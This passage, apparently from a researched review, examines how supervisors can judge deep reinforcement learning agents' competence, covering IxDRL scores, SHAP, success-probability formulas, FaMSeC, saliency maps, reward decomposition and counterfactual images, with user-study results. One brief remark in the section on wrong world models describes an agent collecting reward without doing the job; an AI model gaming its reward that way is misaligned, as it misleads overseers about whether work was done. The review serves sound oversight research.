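A supervisor can see before the battle whether the agent starts with Marines or Marauders, and whether the map contains the building that provides Banshees. Confidence was low in every group with tanks, and Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio conclude that the agent never properly learned to use them. They don't give a success rate for each group, so a supervisor would know that these conditions matter but not how much.

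The other dimensions added less information. Average riskiness differed from average confidence by at most 0.13 in any group. Average incongruity ranged only from −0.01 to 0.01 across groups, yet the researchers interpret the scores as clear signs that the agent over- or underestimated its prospects in some groups.

### Finding what drives the scores

Sequeira and Gervasio used SHAP, which divides a model's prediction among its inputs, to find out which parts of a situation go with a high or low score. The StarCraft agent receives the battle as layers of a map, which are hard to interpret one point at a time, so the researchers described each moment with 529 readable features, such as the health of each army, the distance to the command centre and the current orders. They trained a separate model, made of many small decision trees, to predict each score from these features.

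SHAP starts from the average prediction and calculates how far each feature moves it. In an invented example, the average confidence in using the Banshees is 0.6, and the model predicts −0.2 for a moment with two unusual features: the Banshees have turned away from the command centre, and the ground units are in a fight. Given only the turn, the model would predict 0.2, and given only the fight, 0.4.

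| | Effect if added first | Effect if added second | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banshees turned away | 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 | −0.2 − 0.4 = −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Ground units in a fight | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | −0.2 − 0.2 = −0.4 | −0.3 |

The two SHAP values add up to −0.8, the full change from 0.6 to −0.2. With more features, SHAP averages over all the orders in which they could be added, or uses a shortcut that gives the same result.

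Across all the runs, the features that most affected the value score were the distance to the command centre and the enemy, the health of both armies, and whether the agent was attacking the command centre. The score was higher when the agent's units were healthy, the enemy was weak, and an attack was close to its target. Any StarCraft player would expect this, so the result is a useful check that the agent's estimates are sensible, but it doesn't reveal an unknown weakness.

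The researchers also looked for individual moments with scores far from the average. In one run, the agent's confidence in using its Banshee aircraft suddenly dropped around step 85. The SHAP values and a replay showed that the Banshees had turned away from the command centre and that the agent's units had started targeting enemy Marauders. Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that the Banshees had to help the ground units, and suggest keeping ground units out of fights when Banshees are available. They don't report how this run ended or whether their advice would have improved the results, so the drop may not have signalled trouble.

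Some of these explanations are circular because the features include the agent's own orders. For example, saying that confidence in the Banshees' orders fell because they stopped attacking the command centre partly explains the agent's choice by that same choice. SHAP also explains the separate model rather than the agent's network, and a feature that helps predict a score does not necessarily cause it.

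The separate models predicted goal conduciveness and incongruity, the two scores that respond to sudden changes, too poorly for SHAP to explain those scores. The models for the other scores are probably less accurate than reported, because the researchers assigned individual moments at random to training or testing. A model could therefore be trained on one moment of a run and tested on the next, which is almost identical.

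### Confidence in an action and the chance of success

The Hopper agent is the clearest evidence that the confidence score doesn't measure competence. Sequeira and Gervasio rate it the best performer of the three agents, and its rewards varied by only about 3% from run to run. Yet its mean confidence was −0.8, on a scale where −1 is the minimum. A supervisor who interpreted this score as the chance of success would take over from the most reliable agent.

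Hopper's confidence in moving its foot joint rose to about 0.3 when it was preparing to jump and was lowest in mid-air, where the foot has little effect. So the score seems to reflect how much the choice of action matters, much like the importance scores used for behaviour summaries. Training with soft actor-critic may also have lowered the score, because this method rewards an agent for varying its actions. Each of the three agents used a different algorithm, which makes comparing their confidence scores even less meaningful.

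An agent can also be confident but perform badly. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) describes an agent for simulated cyberattacks that failed to learn as its action entropy collapsed towards zero, meaning it chose almost the same action every time. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024) lists a sharp drop in entropy among the symptoms of a faulty agent, although a gradual decline is normal as an agent learns. Both papers study agents during training, but a finished agent that had settled on a bad habit would also get a high confidence score.

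A more direct test comes from robots that learn by copying demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) studied networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They treated the average probability of the chosen movements as a prediction of success and compared it with the results of 500 simulated attempts for each set of tasks. They also tracked one network's predictions during the attempts. These were most accurate around the middle, when confidence differed most between attempts that would succeed and attempts that would fail, and often got worse towards the end. After a failure that can't be undone, the network may still give its next movement a high probability.

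Action probabilities can contain some information about success. *CalVLA* (2026) tries to strengthen this link by using the outcomes of the network's attempts to adjust the network, so that its action probabilities are higher in successful attempts than in failed ones. IxDRL leaves the network unchanged and computes confidence without using outcomes.

How familiar a situation is to the network may be a better guide to its competence. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) discuss earlier work by Römer and colleagues on similar robots, in which disagreement between separately trained policies tracked task success more closely than entropy did. Keller and colleagues' own method needs less computation. It measures how far a situation lies from the training demonstrations in a single network's internal representation, and it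 was about as good as comparing two policies at ranking tasks by the robot's failure rate.

However, Keller and colleagues found that a score can do well on this kind of test mostly by recognising which tasks the training covered poorly, even if it is poor at predicting which attempts at a given task will fail. If the same holds for IxDRL, which compares models of the environment instead of policies, familiarity could help a supervisor decide which jobs to delegate but might not help them much in deciding when to take over.

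The researchers had both the scores and the outcomes of the StarCraft runs, so they could have checked directly whether the scores predicted winning. For example, they could have compared how often the agent went on to win after high and low scores on each dimension at step 50. Neither the 2022 paper nor the 2023 paper reports such a comparison. The groups of runs provide only weak evidence. The value score was clearly higher in the group where Banshees destroyed the command centre than in the group where Marines attacked it or died elsewhere (0.04 against −0.39), but confidence was almost the same (0.36 against 0.31).

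### A tool for designers so far

Sequeira and Gervasio acknowledge that they did not run a user study, and call their experiments a necessary first step. In their conclusion, they name agent designers with expertise in reinforcement learning as the current audience. They were also exploring alerts for non-technical operators that would appear when the agent was about to violate a condition the operator had set.

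The US defence research agency DARPA funded their work. Its *Competency-Aware Machine Learning* programme aims to give human operators insight into the machines available for a mission and to help determine how much autonomy each should have. SRI won a $4.7 million contract in this programme in September 2019, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*. The IxDRL paper credits a DARPA contract without naming the programme, but it is probably the same one.

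Neither SRI nor anyone else appears to have published a user test of IxDRL since. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) describes user tests of systems that report their chance of success directly. The gap is common in the field. Dorsch and Moll (2025) reviewed work on explainable reinforcement learning from 2017 to 2025 and found that researchers rarely measure whether explanations lead to better decisions.

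## Agents that report their own chance of success

Competence scores like those of IxDRL describe what happens inside a network, so the user still has to work out whether the job will succeed. A more direct approach is to estimate the chance of success and tell the user.

A user can easily act on an agent's estimate of its chance of success. Suppose a dispatcher gains $10 for each delivery a robot truck completes, loses $50 if thieves catch the truck, and pays $2 to cancel a run. If p is the chance of success, approving the run earns 10p − 50(1 − p) dollars on average, which is better than cancelling when p is above 80%. The dispatcher doesn't need to know how the truck picks its route, but the estimate has to be right for that run.

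### Turning action values into a probability

Introspection-based explanation starts from the action values that many agents already compute, and converts them with the formula

P(success) ≈ (1 − σ) × (½ log₁₀(Q(s,a) / R) + 1)

Here R is the reward for completing the task, and σ allows for randomness in the results of actions. Values below 0 are set to 0, and values above 1 are set to 1. The logarithm is there because of discounting. If the only reward is R and it arrives n steps later, then Q(s,a) = γⁿR, which shrinks exponentially as n grows, while its logarithm falls linearly.

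The method needs no extra training, and it works with deep Q-networks as well as tables. In 2021, Ayala and co-authors extended it to non-episodic tasks, which have no natural end, so someone first has to decide what counts as success, such as surviving the next 500 steps. They computed the probabilities for a deep agent playing an Atari game but did not test them on users.

The result can be far from the real chance of success, even if the action values are exactly right. The table uses γ = 0.9 and σ = 0.

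| Situation | Real chance of success | Result of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Certain success on this move | 100% | 100% |
| Certain success 20 steps later | 100% | 54% |
| Certain success 50 steps later | 100% | 0% |
| Even chance on this move, otherwise failure | 50% | 85% |
| One chance in ten on this move, otherwise failure | 10% | 50% |

With the 80% rule, the dispatcher would approve a coin toss and cancel a delivery that was certain to arrive in 20 steps.

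An action value is the probability of success if the agent gets a reward of 1 for success and nothing for anything else, later rewards count in full (γ = 1), and every run ends in success or failure. The return is then always 1 or 0, so its average is the share of runs that succeed. Many agents don't meet these conditions. The CERN controller, for example, gets a small penalty at every step.

Developers could avoid this by training a second set of values on success alone, without changing the policy. These values would still be estimates, and the standard Q-learning update would tend to make them too high, because taking the maximum of several noisy estimates favours those that err upwards.

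### Comparing simulated runs with a standard

Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC) instead simulates the job many times before it starts and compares the results with a standard that a person sets. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018) developed part of the framework in *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, and *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* describes the full framework, which has five factors.

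| Factor | Question |
|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | How do the likely results compare with what the user requires? |
| Solver quality | How good is the agent's way of choosing actions, compared with a trusted reference? |
| Model and data validity | Does the agent's model of the world match what really happens? |
| Alignment with user intent | Does the task the agent is solving match what the user wants? |
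| Historical performance | How did earlier jobs of this kind turn out? |

Only outcome assessment and solver quality have worked-out formulas so far. Israelsen and colleagues illustrate the difference with an athlete who plays very well but is too far behind to win, which corresponds to high solver quality and a low outcome assessment.

Their test problem is a truck that has to reach its destination before a pursuer catches it. In the later paper, the truck carries doughnuts and the pursuer is a motorcycle gang. The truck earns 1,000 points for arriving, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it, and loses 100 for each step on the road. The software simulates many runs and adds up the points, z, from each. It then compares these totals with z*, the lowest total the user would accept:

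U = average of (z − z*), counting runs below z* as 0

L = average of (z* − z), counting runs above z* as 0

outcome assessment = (U − L) / (U + L)

The score runs from −1 to 1, and it is 0 when the surpluses and shortfalls balance. Suppose 100 simulated runs turn out like this (the figures are invented):

| Result | Runs | Points per run |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives after 4 steps | 40 | 1,000 − 400 = 600 |
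| Arrives after 9 steps | 30 | 1,000 − 900 = 100 |
| Caught after 3 steps | 30 | −1,000 − 300 = −1,300 |

If the user only wants to break even, z* is 0. Then U = 0.4 × 600 + 0.3 × 100 = 270 and L = 0.3 × 1,300 = 390, so the score is −120 / 660 = −0.18. The truck arrives in 70% of the runs, but the score is negative because a capture loses far more points than an arrival gains. If the user would accept a loss of 500 points, the score rises to 0.44. If the user wants a gain of at least 500, it falls to −0.89. A supervisor who sees the score without z* can't tell whether a low score reflects a poor agent or a demanding standard.

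Very different jobs can also get the same score. An even chance of gaining or losing 1 point scores 0, and so does an even chance of gaining or losing 1,000.

A simpler version ignores the size of each gain or loss and only counts runs. U becomes the share of runs that meet the standard, and L the share that don't. In the example these are 0.7 and 0.3, which gives a score of 0.4. This score is the probability of success, P, on a different scale (score = 2P − 1), so the software could show the dispatcher "70%" instead.

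### Whether the job or the agent is to blame

A low outcome assessment may mean that the job is impossible or only that this agent can't do it. In one simulation, the truck scored −1 on a map with several escape routes because its planning software had stopped before it found a good plan, so a better planner would have been worth trying.

Solver quality is meant to catch such cases. It compares the agent's returns with those of a trusted solver, such as a slower program with more computing time. Running the trusted solver before every job would take too long, so a separate model, trained on jobs that the trusted solver has already done, predicts its average return and the spread of its returns. The comparison works like this:

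M = ± √(|difference in average return| / range of returns) × H

solver quality = 2 / (1 + exp(−5M))

M is positive if the agent's average is higher than the trusted solver's. The range runs from the lowest to the highest return in the training data. H is the Hellinger distance, which the Frogger study used to compare answers with results. Solver quality lies between 0 and 2, and a score of 1 means the agent is as good as the trusted solver.

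(Both papers print M divided by 5 instead of multiplied by it. This is probably a misprint, because M = 1 would then score only 1.10, while the papers describe the score as close to its limit by that point. The later paper also reverses the sign, which contradicts its own explanation.)

The 100 invented runs average −120 points, with a standard deviation of about 800. Suppose the trusted solver would average 280 with the same standard deviation, and the range of returns is 2,500. The square-root term is then √(400 / 2,500) = 0.4 and H is 0.18, so M is −0.07 and solver quality is 0.83. The agent is somewhat worse than the trusted solver, so a better planner might improve the odds.

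This use of H assumes that the returns follow a bell curve. The truck's returns instead form two clusters, one for arrivals and one for captures, and *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* acknowledges that the assumption can be unrealistic.

The score did detect a real limit in the truck's planning. On a map with 13 junctions, planners that looked 6 to 10 steps ahead scored about as well as the trusted one, which looked 9 ahead. On a map with 45 junctions, planners that looked 7 or 10 steps ahead were far worse than one that looked 25 ahead. A dispatcher could use this because a map's size is easy to see before the truck leaves.

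### How far this applies to deep agents

In most of the tests, the truck chose its actions using Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates possible sequences of moves before each decision. It never used a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning. A neural network was used only to predict the trusted solver's returns.

Outcome assessment needs only a policy and some way to simulate the results, so it can work for a deep agent that has learned a model of its environment. According to *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, other studies have used the version that counts runs with such agents. Model-free agents, such as deep Q-networks, learn values or a policy without a model of the environment, so it is much harder to predict their results in full. Developers could run these agents in the simulator that trained them, but the score would be only as accurate as the simulator.

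Solver quality is harder to transfer to deep networks. It would require a trusted policy that is better than the network, or at least good enough to serve as a benchmark. The published tests cover only tree search.

### What supervisors did with the reports

Israelsen and colleagues tested the two scores on 255 online workers who supervised the doughnut truck. Each worker saw randomly generated maps with different positions for the truck, the gang and the destination, and approved or cancelled each run. Some saw a written report based on the outcome assessment, some saw one based on solver quality, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Successful deliveries increased their pay, while captures carried a heavy penalty and cancellations a light one.

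People who saw both reports completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups and reported slightly more trust in the truck's planner. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* summarises these results without giving the number of deliveries or captures in each group.

A higher number of deliveries alone doesn't show that people chose better, because a supervisor who approves every run will complete the most deliveries possible but also have the most trucks captured. The heavy penalty discouraged this strategy. The paper interprets the small rise in trust as a sign that people's expectations matched the truck's real abilities, but an average trust rating can't establish that.

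Two follow-up studies on navigation and search tasks had similar results. One also gave some people randomly generated reports, which helps check that a report's content matters and not just its presence. The other used a physical robot, whose successes and failures had visible consequences.

None of this evidence comes from people supervising a deep network, and the control group in the truck study had no table of success rates to consult. But the reports had an advantage over such a table because they assessed the particular map in front of the supervisor. The scores also helped predict the outcomes of single runs. In a simulation of one delivery on each of 341 maps, successes were more common where both scores were high, although some runs with low scores succeeded by luck.

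### Learning which conditions lead to failure

A percentage doesn't tell a supervisor what would have to change for the agent to do better. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2020), in *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data*, try to identify the conditions that lead to success or failure. Their agent moves around an 8 × 8 grid, where it should collect up to three fuel pods and reach a goal before a pursuer catches it. Their method has four steps:

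1. Run the agent many times from random starting positions.
2. Describe each moment with 132 readable features, such as whether the agent is farther from the goal than the pursuer is.
3. Have an expert list the milestones of the task, which here are reaching a fuel pod, reaching the goal and getting caught. Label each moment with a strategy based on the milestone that the agent reaches next.
4. Train one decision tree to predict success or failure from the starting position, and another to predict the strategy from the current features.

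The runs can be real or imagined. In imagined runs, a trained neural network predicts each next position of the agent and the pursuer, so the agent never has to act in the real environment. The agent is a planner, not a deep policy, and uses this network to compare sequences of moves. The study did not involve users.

Each path through a tree is a rule that a program could turn into a sentence. For example, if the agent is closer to the goal than to the fuel pod nearest the goal, it heads straight for the goal. Acharya and colleagues produce the trees but leave generating the sentences to later work.

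They tested all the trees on real runs.

| Prediction | Training runs | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | Real | 87% | 66% |
| Success or failure | Imagined | 86% | 63% |
| Strategy | Real | 78% | 44% |
| Strategy | Imagined | 76% | 38% |

Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for each possible answer, so rare answers count as much as common ones. Guessing between success and failure would score 50%. The tree trained on real runs had 87% accuracy and 66% balanced accuracy, which means it recognised only between 32% and 45% of the rarer outcome. If failures were rarer, as seems likely, the tree missed more than half of them, and a supervisor who relied on its rules would not be warned about most failures.

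The imagined runs did nearly as well as the real ones, which is encouraging for jobs where a failed test would be expensive. But the two sets of trees ordered the conditions differently, which Acharya and colleagues say may reveal differences between the learned model and the real environment.

### When the agent's model of the world is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that they estimate the chance of success from the same values or model that the agent uses to choose its actions. If those are wrong, the agent will choose badly and still report a high chance of success.

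Suppose the truck has to make the correct turn at five junctions in a row, and its model gives it a 90% chance at each one. The reported chance of success is then 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%. On a wet day the real chance is 60% per junction, so the chance of success is only 0.6⁵ ≈ 8%. Simulating 10,000 runs instead of 100 makes the 59% look more precise but doesn't correct it, because every run uses the same wrong 90%.

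*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* acknowledges the problem and compares it to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves. As one safeguard, it suggests using the factors to check each other. If model validity scored low, the user would know to distrust the outcome assessment, however good it looked. This is sensible, but the paper gives no general formula for model validity. The obvious test is to compare the model's predictions with logs of earlier jobs, but these don't exist when the truck first enters a new town.

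The software can also check the model during the job and recompute the outcome assessment if events are very unlikely according to the model. In the wet example, four wrong turns in ten would be a strong sign of trouble, because the model gives a result at least that bad only a 1.3% chance. But a five-junction job would be over by then, so the check would be more useful on long jobs or for deciding about the next job. Recomputing also helps only if the new simulations account for what went wrong. If they still used the 90% figure, they would repeat the same mistake from a new starting point.

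Another safeguard is to compare the reports with results. The paper recommends the Brier score, which is the average of

(reported probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better. Take the invented agent from the start, which succeeds in 90% of dry jobs and 30% of wet ones, and suppose it reports 90% every time. Its Brier score is 0.09 on dry jobs and 0.57 on wet ones, where an honest report of 30% would have scored 0.21. Developers who tested it only in dry weather would see the 0.09 and conclude that its reports were accurate. (A good Brier score also doesn't mean that the agent is any good. One that always fails and always reports 0% gets a perfect score.)

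Letting the user set the standard also gives some protection, because the software can't lower it to make the agent look better. But a fixed standard doesn't correct a wrong forecast. It can even make things worse if it uses the same reward as the agent, because an agent that collects reward without doing the job will then meet the standard.

The paper acknowledges that some blind spots will remain, because the software can detect only the kinds of problem its designers built it to look for. It also assumes that the agent perceives its surroundings correctly, so a truck that fails to see the gang could still report good odds. A separate warning that the situation is unfamiliar, such as IxDRL's familiarity score, might show the dispatcher when to ignore the percentage. The truck study did not test this. Its simulated deliveries followed the same rules as the planner's model, so supervisors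 never had to decide whether to believe a confident report that was wrong because of something the model couldn't represent.

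## Explaining single decisions and goals

A reported chance of success comes without reasons, so a supervisor can't easily tell a sound estimate from a mistaken one. Local explanations give reasons for one decision at a time. They can mark the part of the scene that influenced the choice, break down the reward the agent expects from that choice, or show what change to the scene would have led the agent to act differently. Researchers have tested all three with people and deep agents, but they usually asked participants which goal the agent was pursuing or what information it was using, and rarely asked about its competence.

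### Marking the parts of the scene that matter

A saliency map is an image overlay that marks the parts of the input that most affected the agent's choice. One way to make one is to alter one small part of the input at a time and record how the agent's action values change. For example, a program can remove single pieces from a chessboard or blur small patches of a video game screen.

Earlier versions of this method measured how much each change altered the state value, the action probabilities or the value of the chosen action. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, object that this marks too much. Removing a queen changes the value of almost every chess move, so the queen gets a high score even if it has nothing to do with the move in question. Their own method, Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA), scores each feature of a state s in which the agent chose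 action â:

1. Change the feature to get an altered state s′, and compute the action values there.
2. Turn the action values in each state into shares that add up to 1, with P(s,â) = exp(Q(s,â)) / Σ exp(Q(s,a)).
3. Compute how far the share of the chosen action falls: Δp = P(s,â) − P(s′,â).
4. Leave out the chosen action, turn the remaining values into shares in the same way, and measure how much they changed with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 if the shares stayed the same. Then compute K = 1 / (1 + D).
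5. Combine the two results:

saliency = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

This is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so it is low if either is low. Suppose a car can brake, steer left or steer right, these actions have invented values of 2, 1 and 1, and the car brakes.

| Removed from the scene | New values (brake, left, right) | Δp | K | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian ahead | 0, 1, 1 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.59 |
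| Rain | 3, 2, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Parked van on the left | 2, 3, 1 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

One older method, which uses half the squared change in state value, would score all three at 0.5 because the best available value changes by 1 each time. SARFA correctly ignores the rain, which affects every action equally. It should also give the van a low score, since removing the van mainly makes a different action more attractive, but here the factor K only lowers the score from 0.50 to 0.46.

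These scores don't show whether braking was the right decision or whether the car will stop in time. The network would produce the same map even if the brakes had worn out since training.

Puri and colleagues tested their maps on 40 fairly strong chess players, who each tried to solve 15 puzzles. The maps explained the moves of Stockfish, a chess program that was not a deep reinforcement learning agent. Players solved 72% of puzzles with SARFA maps and 57% with no map. With maps from two older methods they solved only 41% and 25%, so a poor map seems to be worse than none. The paper's text describes the worst of these maps as marginally better than no map, which contradicts its figures. The players were looking for a winning move that Stockfish had presumably already found, so a good map gave them a hint, but the researchers did not ask them how well Stockfish plays.

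### Saliency maps on clips of Pac-Man

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested saliency maps on deep agents and included a question about performance. They trained three deep Q-networks to play Ms. Pac-Man for five million steps each, with different rewards:

- **Regular agent:** It earned reward for points in the game.
- **Power-pill agent:** It earned reward only for eating power pills, which turn the ghosts blue for a short time so that Pac-Man can eat them.
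- **Fear-ghosts agent:** It earned the usual reward but lost an extra 100 whenever a ghost caught it.

The researchers made their maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's value for the chosen action and divides it among the neurons that contributed to it, working backwards layer by layer to the pixels. Their version follows only the strongest contributor through most of the image-processing layers, which keeps the marked areas small. The video showed these areas in green.

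Viewers saw five clips of each agent, picked either at random or with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and shown either with or without the green marking. The study tested all four combinations. Some of the game's nine actions overlap, such as "left" and "up-left", and the agents hardly ever tried some of them, so Huber and colleagues scored importance by the gap between the best and second-best action. They also made ten sets of random clips, in case one set was unusually good or bad.

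Before they began, the 133 online participants, 33 or 34 in each group, played the game and passed a quiz. They described each agent's strategy in writing and selected up to three objects that were most important to the agent, from a list of six that included Pac-Man, power pills and ghosts. They then saw the agents in pairs and chose which one should play on their behalf, earning a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer.

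| | Random clips | Random clips with maps | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the better agent (guessing: 50%) | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Points for picking important objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Satisfaction after the strategy task (1 to 5) | 3.17 | 3.12 | 3.63 | 3.52 |

The choice of clips mattered more than the maps. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips significantly improved people's choice of objects, both with maps (p = 0.00003) and without (p = 0.008). They also helped people choose the better agent, though the effect was significant only without maps (p = 0.014). These results extend the earlier findings for HIGHLIGHTS to deep networks.

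The maps did not significantly improve any score, though two differences came close to significance. Among people who saw random clips, those with maps chose the better agent more often (p = 0.062). Among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, those with maps described the agents' strategies somewhat better, scoring 2.13 points against 1.50 (p = 0.088).

One result suggests that the maps did harm. Among people who saw random clips, those who also saw maps scored half as many points for picking objects as those who didn't. Huber and colleagues seem to have tested only for an improvement, which gave p = 0.965. A test for harm on the same data would give p of about 0.035. With so many comparisons, this result could easily be due to chance, but it is worth following up.

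Choosing the better agent was the only task that concerned performance, and even people in the best group chose the worse agent almost 30% of the time.

### Why the maps helped so little

Many participants seem to have ignored the maps. When they explained their answers about strategy, fewer than a third of the explanations mentioned the green marking, and the share was even lower when they compared agents. Some participants complained that the marking was hard to follow in a moving video.

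Others misread the marking. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good when the marking covered many parts of the screen, because they assumed the agent was considering more information. The marking was spread out because the agent had not yet learned what was important. A supervisor who made this mistake would trust less trained agents more than better trained ones.

Knowledge of AI may help people use the maps. Seventeen participants in the comparison task had taken a course in AI or done research on it. Among them, the four who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with maps averaged 2.5 correct choices out of three, and the five who saw the same clips without maps averaged 1.6. But these groups are small, and end-users are unlikely to have such training.

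Huber and colleagues also tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. They replaced its layers with random numbers one after another, starting with the last. The maps did change, but not enough when only the final layers were random, even though those layers turn features of the picture into action values. A map could therefore show where the network got its information, but little about why it chose left over right.

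Even a perfect saliency map would leave viewers with a lot to work out. If a program labels a photo "dog" and the map marks the dog, little remains to explain. But if the map marks a ghost, Pac-Man may be fleeing it or chasing it. People who saw maps were better at noticing that the agents relied mainly on the area around Pac-Man, while HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips better revealed goals, such as eating blue ghosts. Huber and colleagues suspect that the agents' networks don't focus directly on the objects the agents are pursuing, in which case a saliency map wouldn't show the goal.

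### Splitting the expected reward by source

Reward decomposition explains an action by the kinds of reward the agent expects from it. The network learns a separate action value for each source of reward, and the agent takes the action with the highest total:

Q(s,a) = Q₁(s,a) + Q₂(s,a) + Q₃(s,a) + …

The table shows invented values for a car that drives on a motorway and earns reward for keeping to the right-hand lane, changing lanes and speeding up.

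| Action | Right-hand lane | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 20 | 4 | 6 | 30 |
| Move right | 28 | 7 | 4 | 39 |
| Go faster | 18 | 4 | 12 | 34 |

The car moves right, which scores 5 points more overall than going faster. Moving right gains 10 points for the right-hand lane and 3 for changing lanes, but loses 8 for speed.

The agent uses these numbers to choose, whereas a saliency map is a reconstruction that may not match the network's computations. But developers have to build the separate values into the agent before they train it, and the reward has to split into parts that mean something to the user.

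*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* repeats the design of Huber and colleagues but replaces the saliency maps with bar charts of these values. One study had 127 participants after exclusions and used four deep agents that drove on a motorway. The other had 159 participants and used three deep agents that played Ms. Pac-Man. People who received the charts saw them next to still images, because a chart is hard to read while a video is running. The other groups watched video clips.

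Participants compared two sources of reward at a time and said which one the agent prioritised, or whether it was indifferent, so guessing would be right one time in three. The charts significantly improved accuracy in both games, however the program chose the moments (p < 0.02 for driving and p < 0.001 for Pac-Man). HIGHLIGHTS clips were better than random ones only in Pac-Man, and overall the charts worked no better with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random ones.

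The combination may have helped in harder cases, where an agent's priorities were close. One driving agent, "Fast and Furious", earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. The blue-ghost agent in Pac-Man had similar values for eating blue ghosts and eating normal pills.

| Agent | Random clips | HIGHLIGHTS clips | Random images with charts | HIGHLIGHTS images with charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
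| Fast and Furious | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
| Blue-ghost agent | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

For the blue-ghost agent, no group did better than guessing. The charts helped most when the difference between the bars was obvious.

The test also favoured the charts because they show how much each source of reward contributes, which is nearly what participants were asked. The researchers acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well. In Pac-Man, they had also decided the correct answers partly by observing the agents' action values, which the charts display.

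The height of a bar combines the reward for each item with the number of items the agent expects to collect, so a tall bar doesn't necessarily mean a high reward per item. The normal-pill agent earned 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a blue ghost. The researchers still classed it as preferring normal pills, because the maze contains so many of them.

The charts could show how competent an agent is if one bar represented failure. The Pac-Man agents had a separate value for dying, which carried a penalty of 10 points. If an agent could die only once and later rewards counted in full, a value of −2 for dying would mean an estimated 20% chance of death. In the driving study, a crash carried a penalty of 3 points and ended the run, but the charts divided the value only among the three positive rewards. A viewer could learn that the agent prioritized speed without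 seeing any sign that it might crash. Neither study had participants estimate how often the agents died or crashed.

### Picturing the scene the agent needed

A supervisor often asks for an explanation because the agent did something unexpected. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives the user a counterfactual, a picture of how the scene should have looked for the agent to do what the user expected. The method is for people who can't retrain the agent but can change its surroundings. In the paper's imagined example, a user doesn't realise that the colour of a pallet affects the agent's behaviour. After seeing the picture, the user can change the pallet.

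The method suits model-based agents. To the agent's own forward model (also called a world model), Singh and colleagues add a reverse model, which they train on the same records in the opposite order, so that it predicts the earlier state from the later one. An explanation then takes four steps:

1. The user names the action they expected.
2. The forward model predicts the state this action would have led to.
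3. The reverse model works back from that state to one that could have come before it.
4. The program shows this earlier state as an image beside the real scene.

The reverse model is trained to produce a scene that fits the action, but the policy may not choose that action there. Running the policy on the generated scene would be a simple check, but Singh and colleagues don't report one.

The researchers tested the images with 70 online participants and deep agents that had to make coffee in a small game world. The recipes were deliberately strange, with ingredients such as lava, so that people couldn't rely on common sense. In each of four scenarios, the researchers changed something in the world that made the agent fail or work inefficiently. Everyone watched a video and saw four snapshots from it, and 37 participants also saw a generated image next to each snapshot. Participants then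 had to identify the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess would be right 6% of the time.

| What the researchers changed | Correct with generated images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved a necessary object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked a necessary object | 62% | 27% |
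| Removed a necessary object | 84% | 42% |
| All four scenarios | 65% | 27% |

All these differences are significant. People with the images took about as long to answer as people without them, and found the task less demanding. The result is encouraging because a supervisor can recognise and act on a condition like "it fails if someone moves the milk".

However, the test was easy because Singh and colleagues intentionally trained each agent in a single layout so that any change would confuse it. The reverse model learned from the same layout, so its images were probably close to pictures of the original room. Participants could compare the two pictures and spot the difference. An ordinary photograph of the training room might have worked just as well, but no group received one. If an agent had been trained in many layouts, there would be no single layout for the image to show.

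Participants also found the causes in hindsight, knowing that something was wrong. They didn't have to predict whether the agent would cope with a new change. Singh and colleagues leave it to later work to test whether users can correct an agent by rearranging its surroundings.

People with the images rated their trust significantly higher (p = 0.034), although both groups had just watched the same agents get into trouble four times. If they were rating the agents, nothing they had seen justified the extra trust. Some may have been rating the error reports instead, because the questionnaire referred to "the tool".

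### Recognising an agent's goal

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* compares four kinds of explanation on the same deep agents. The researchers trained a deep Q-network for each of four goals in Ms. Pac-Man: eating dots, eating power pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. They included the last goal to see whether people would recognise one that makes no sense to a human player.

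Each of 100 online participants answered 16 questions, four for each kind of explanation. A question showed a position in the game with an explanation of the agent's decision, and the participant chose the agent's goal from the four. The explanations were:

- **Similar situation:** a video of what the agent did in a similar position during training.
- **Reward forecast:** a description and chart of the reward the agent expects at each of the next 40 steps.
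- **Next action:** a sentence that names the agent's next move.
- **Saliency map:** an image made with SARFA.

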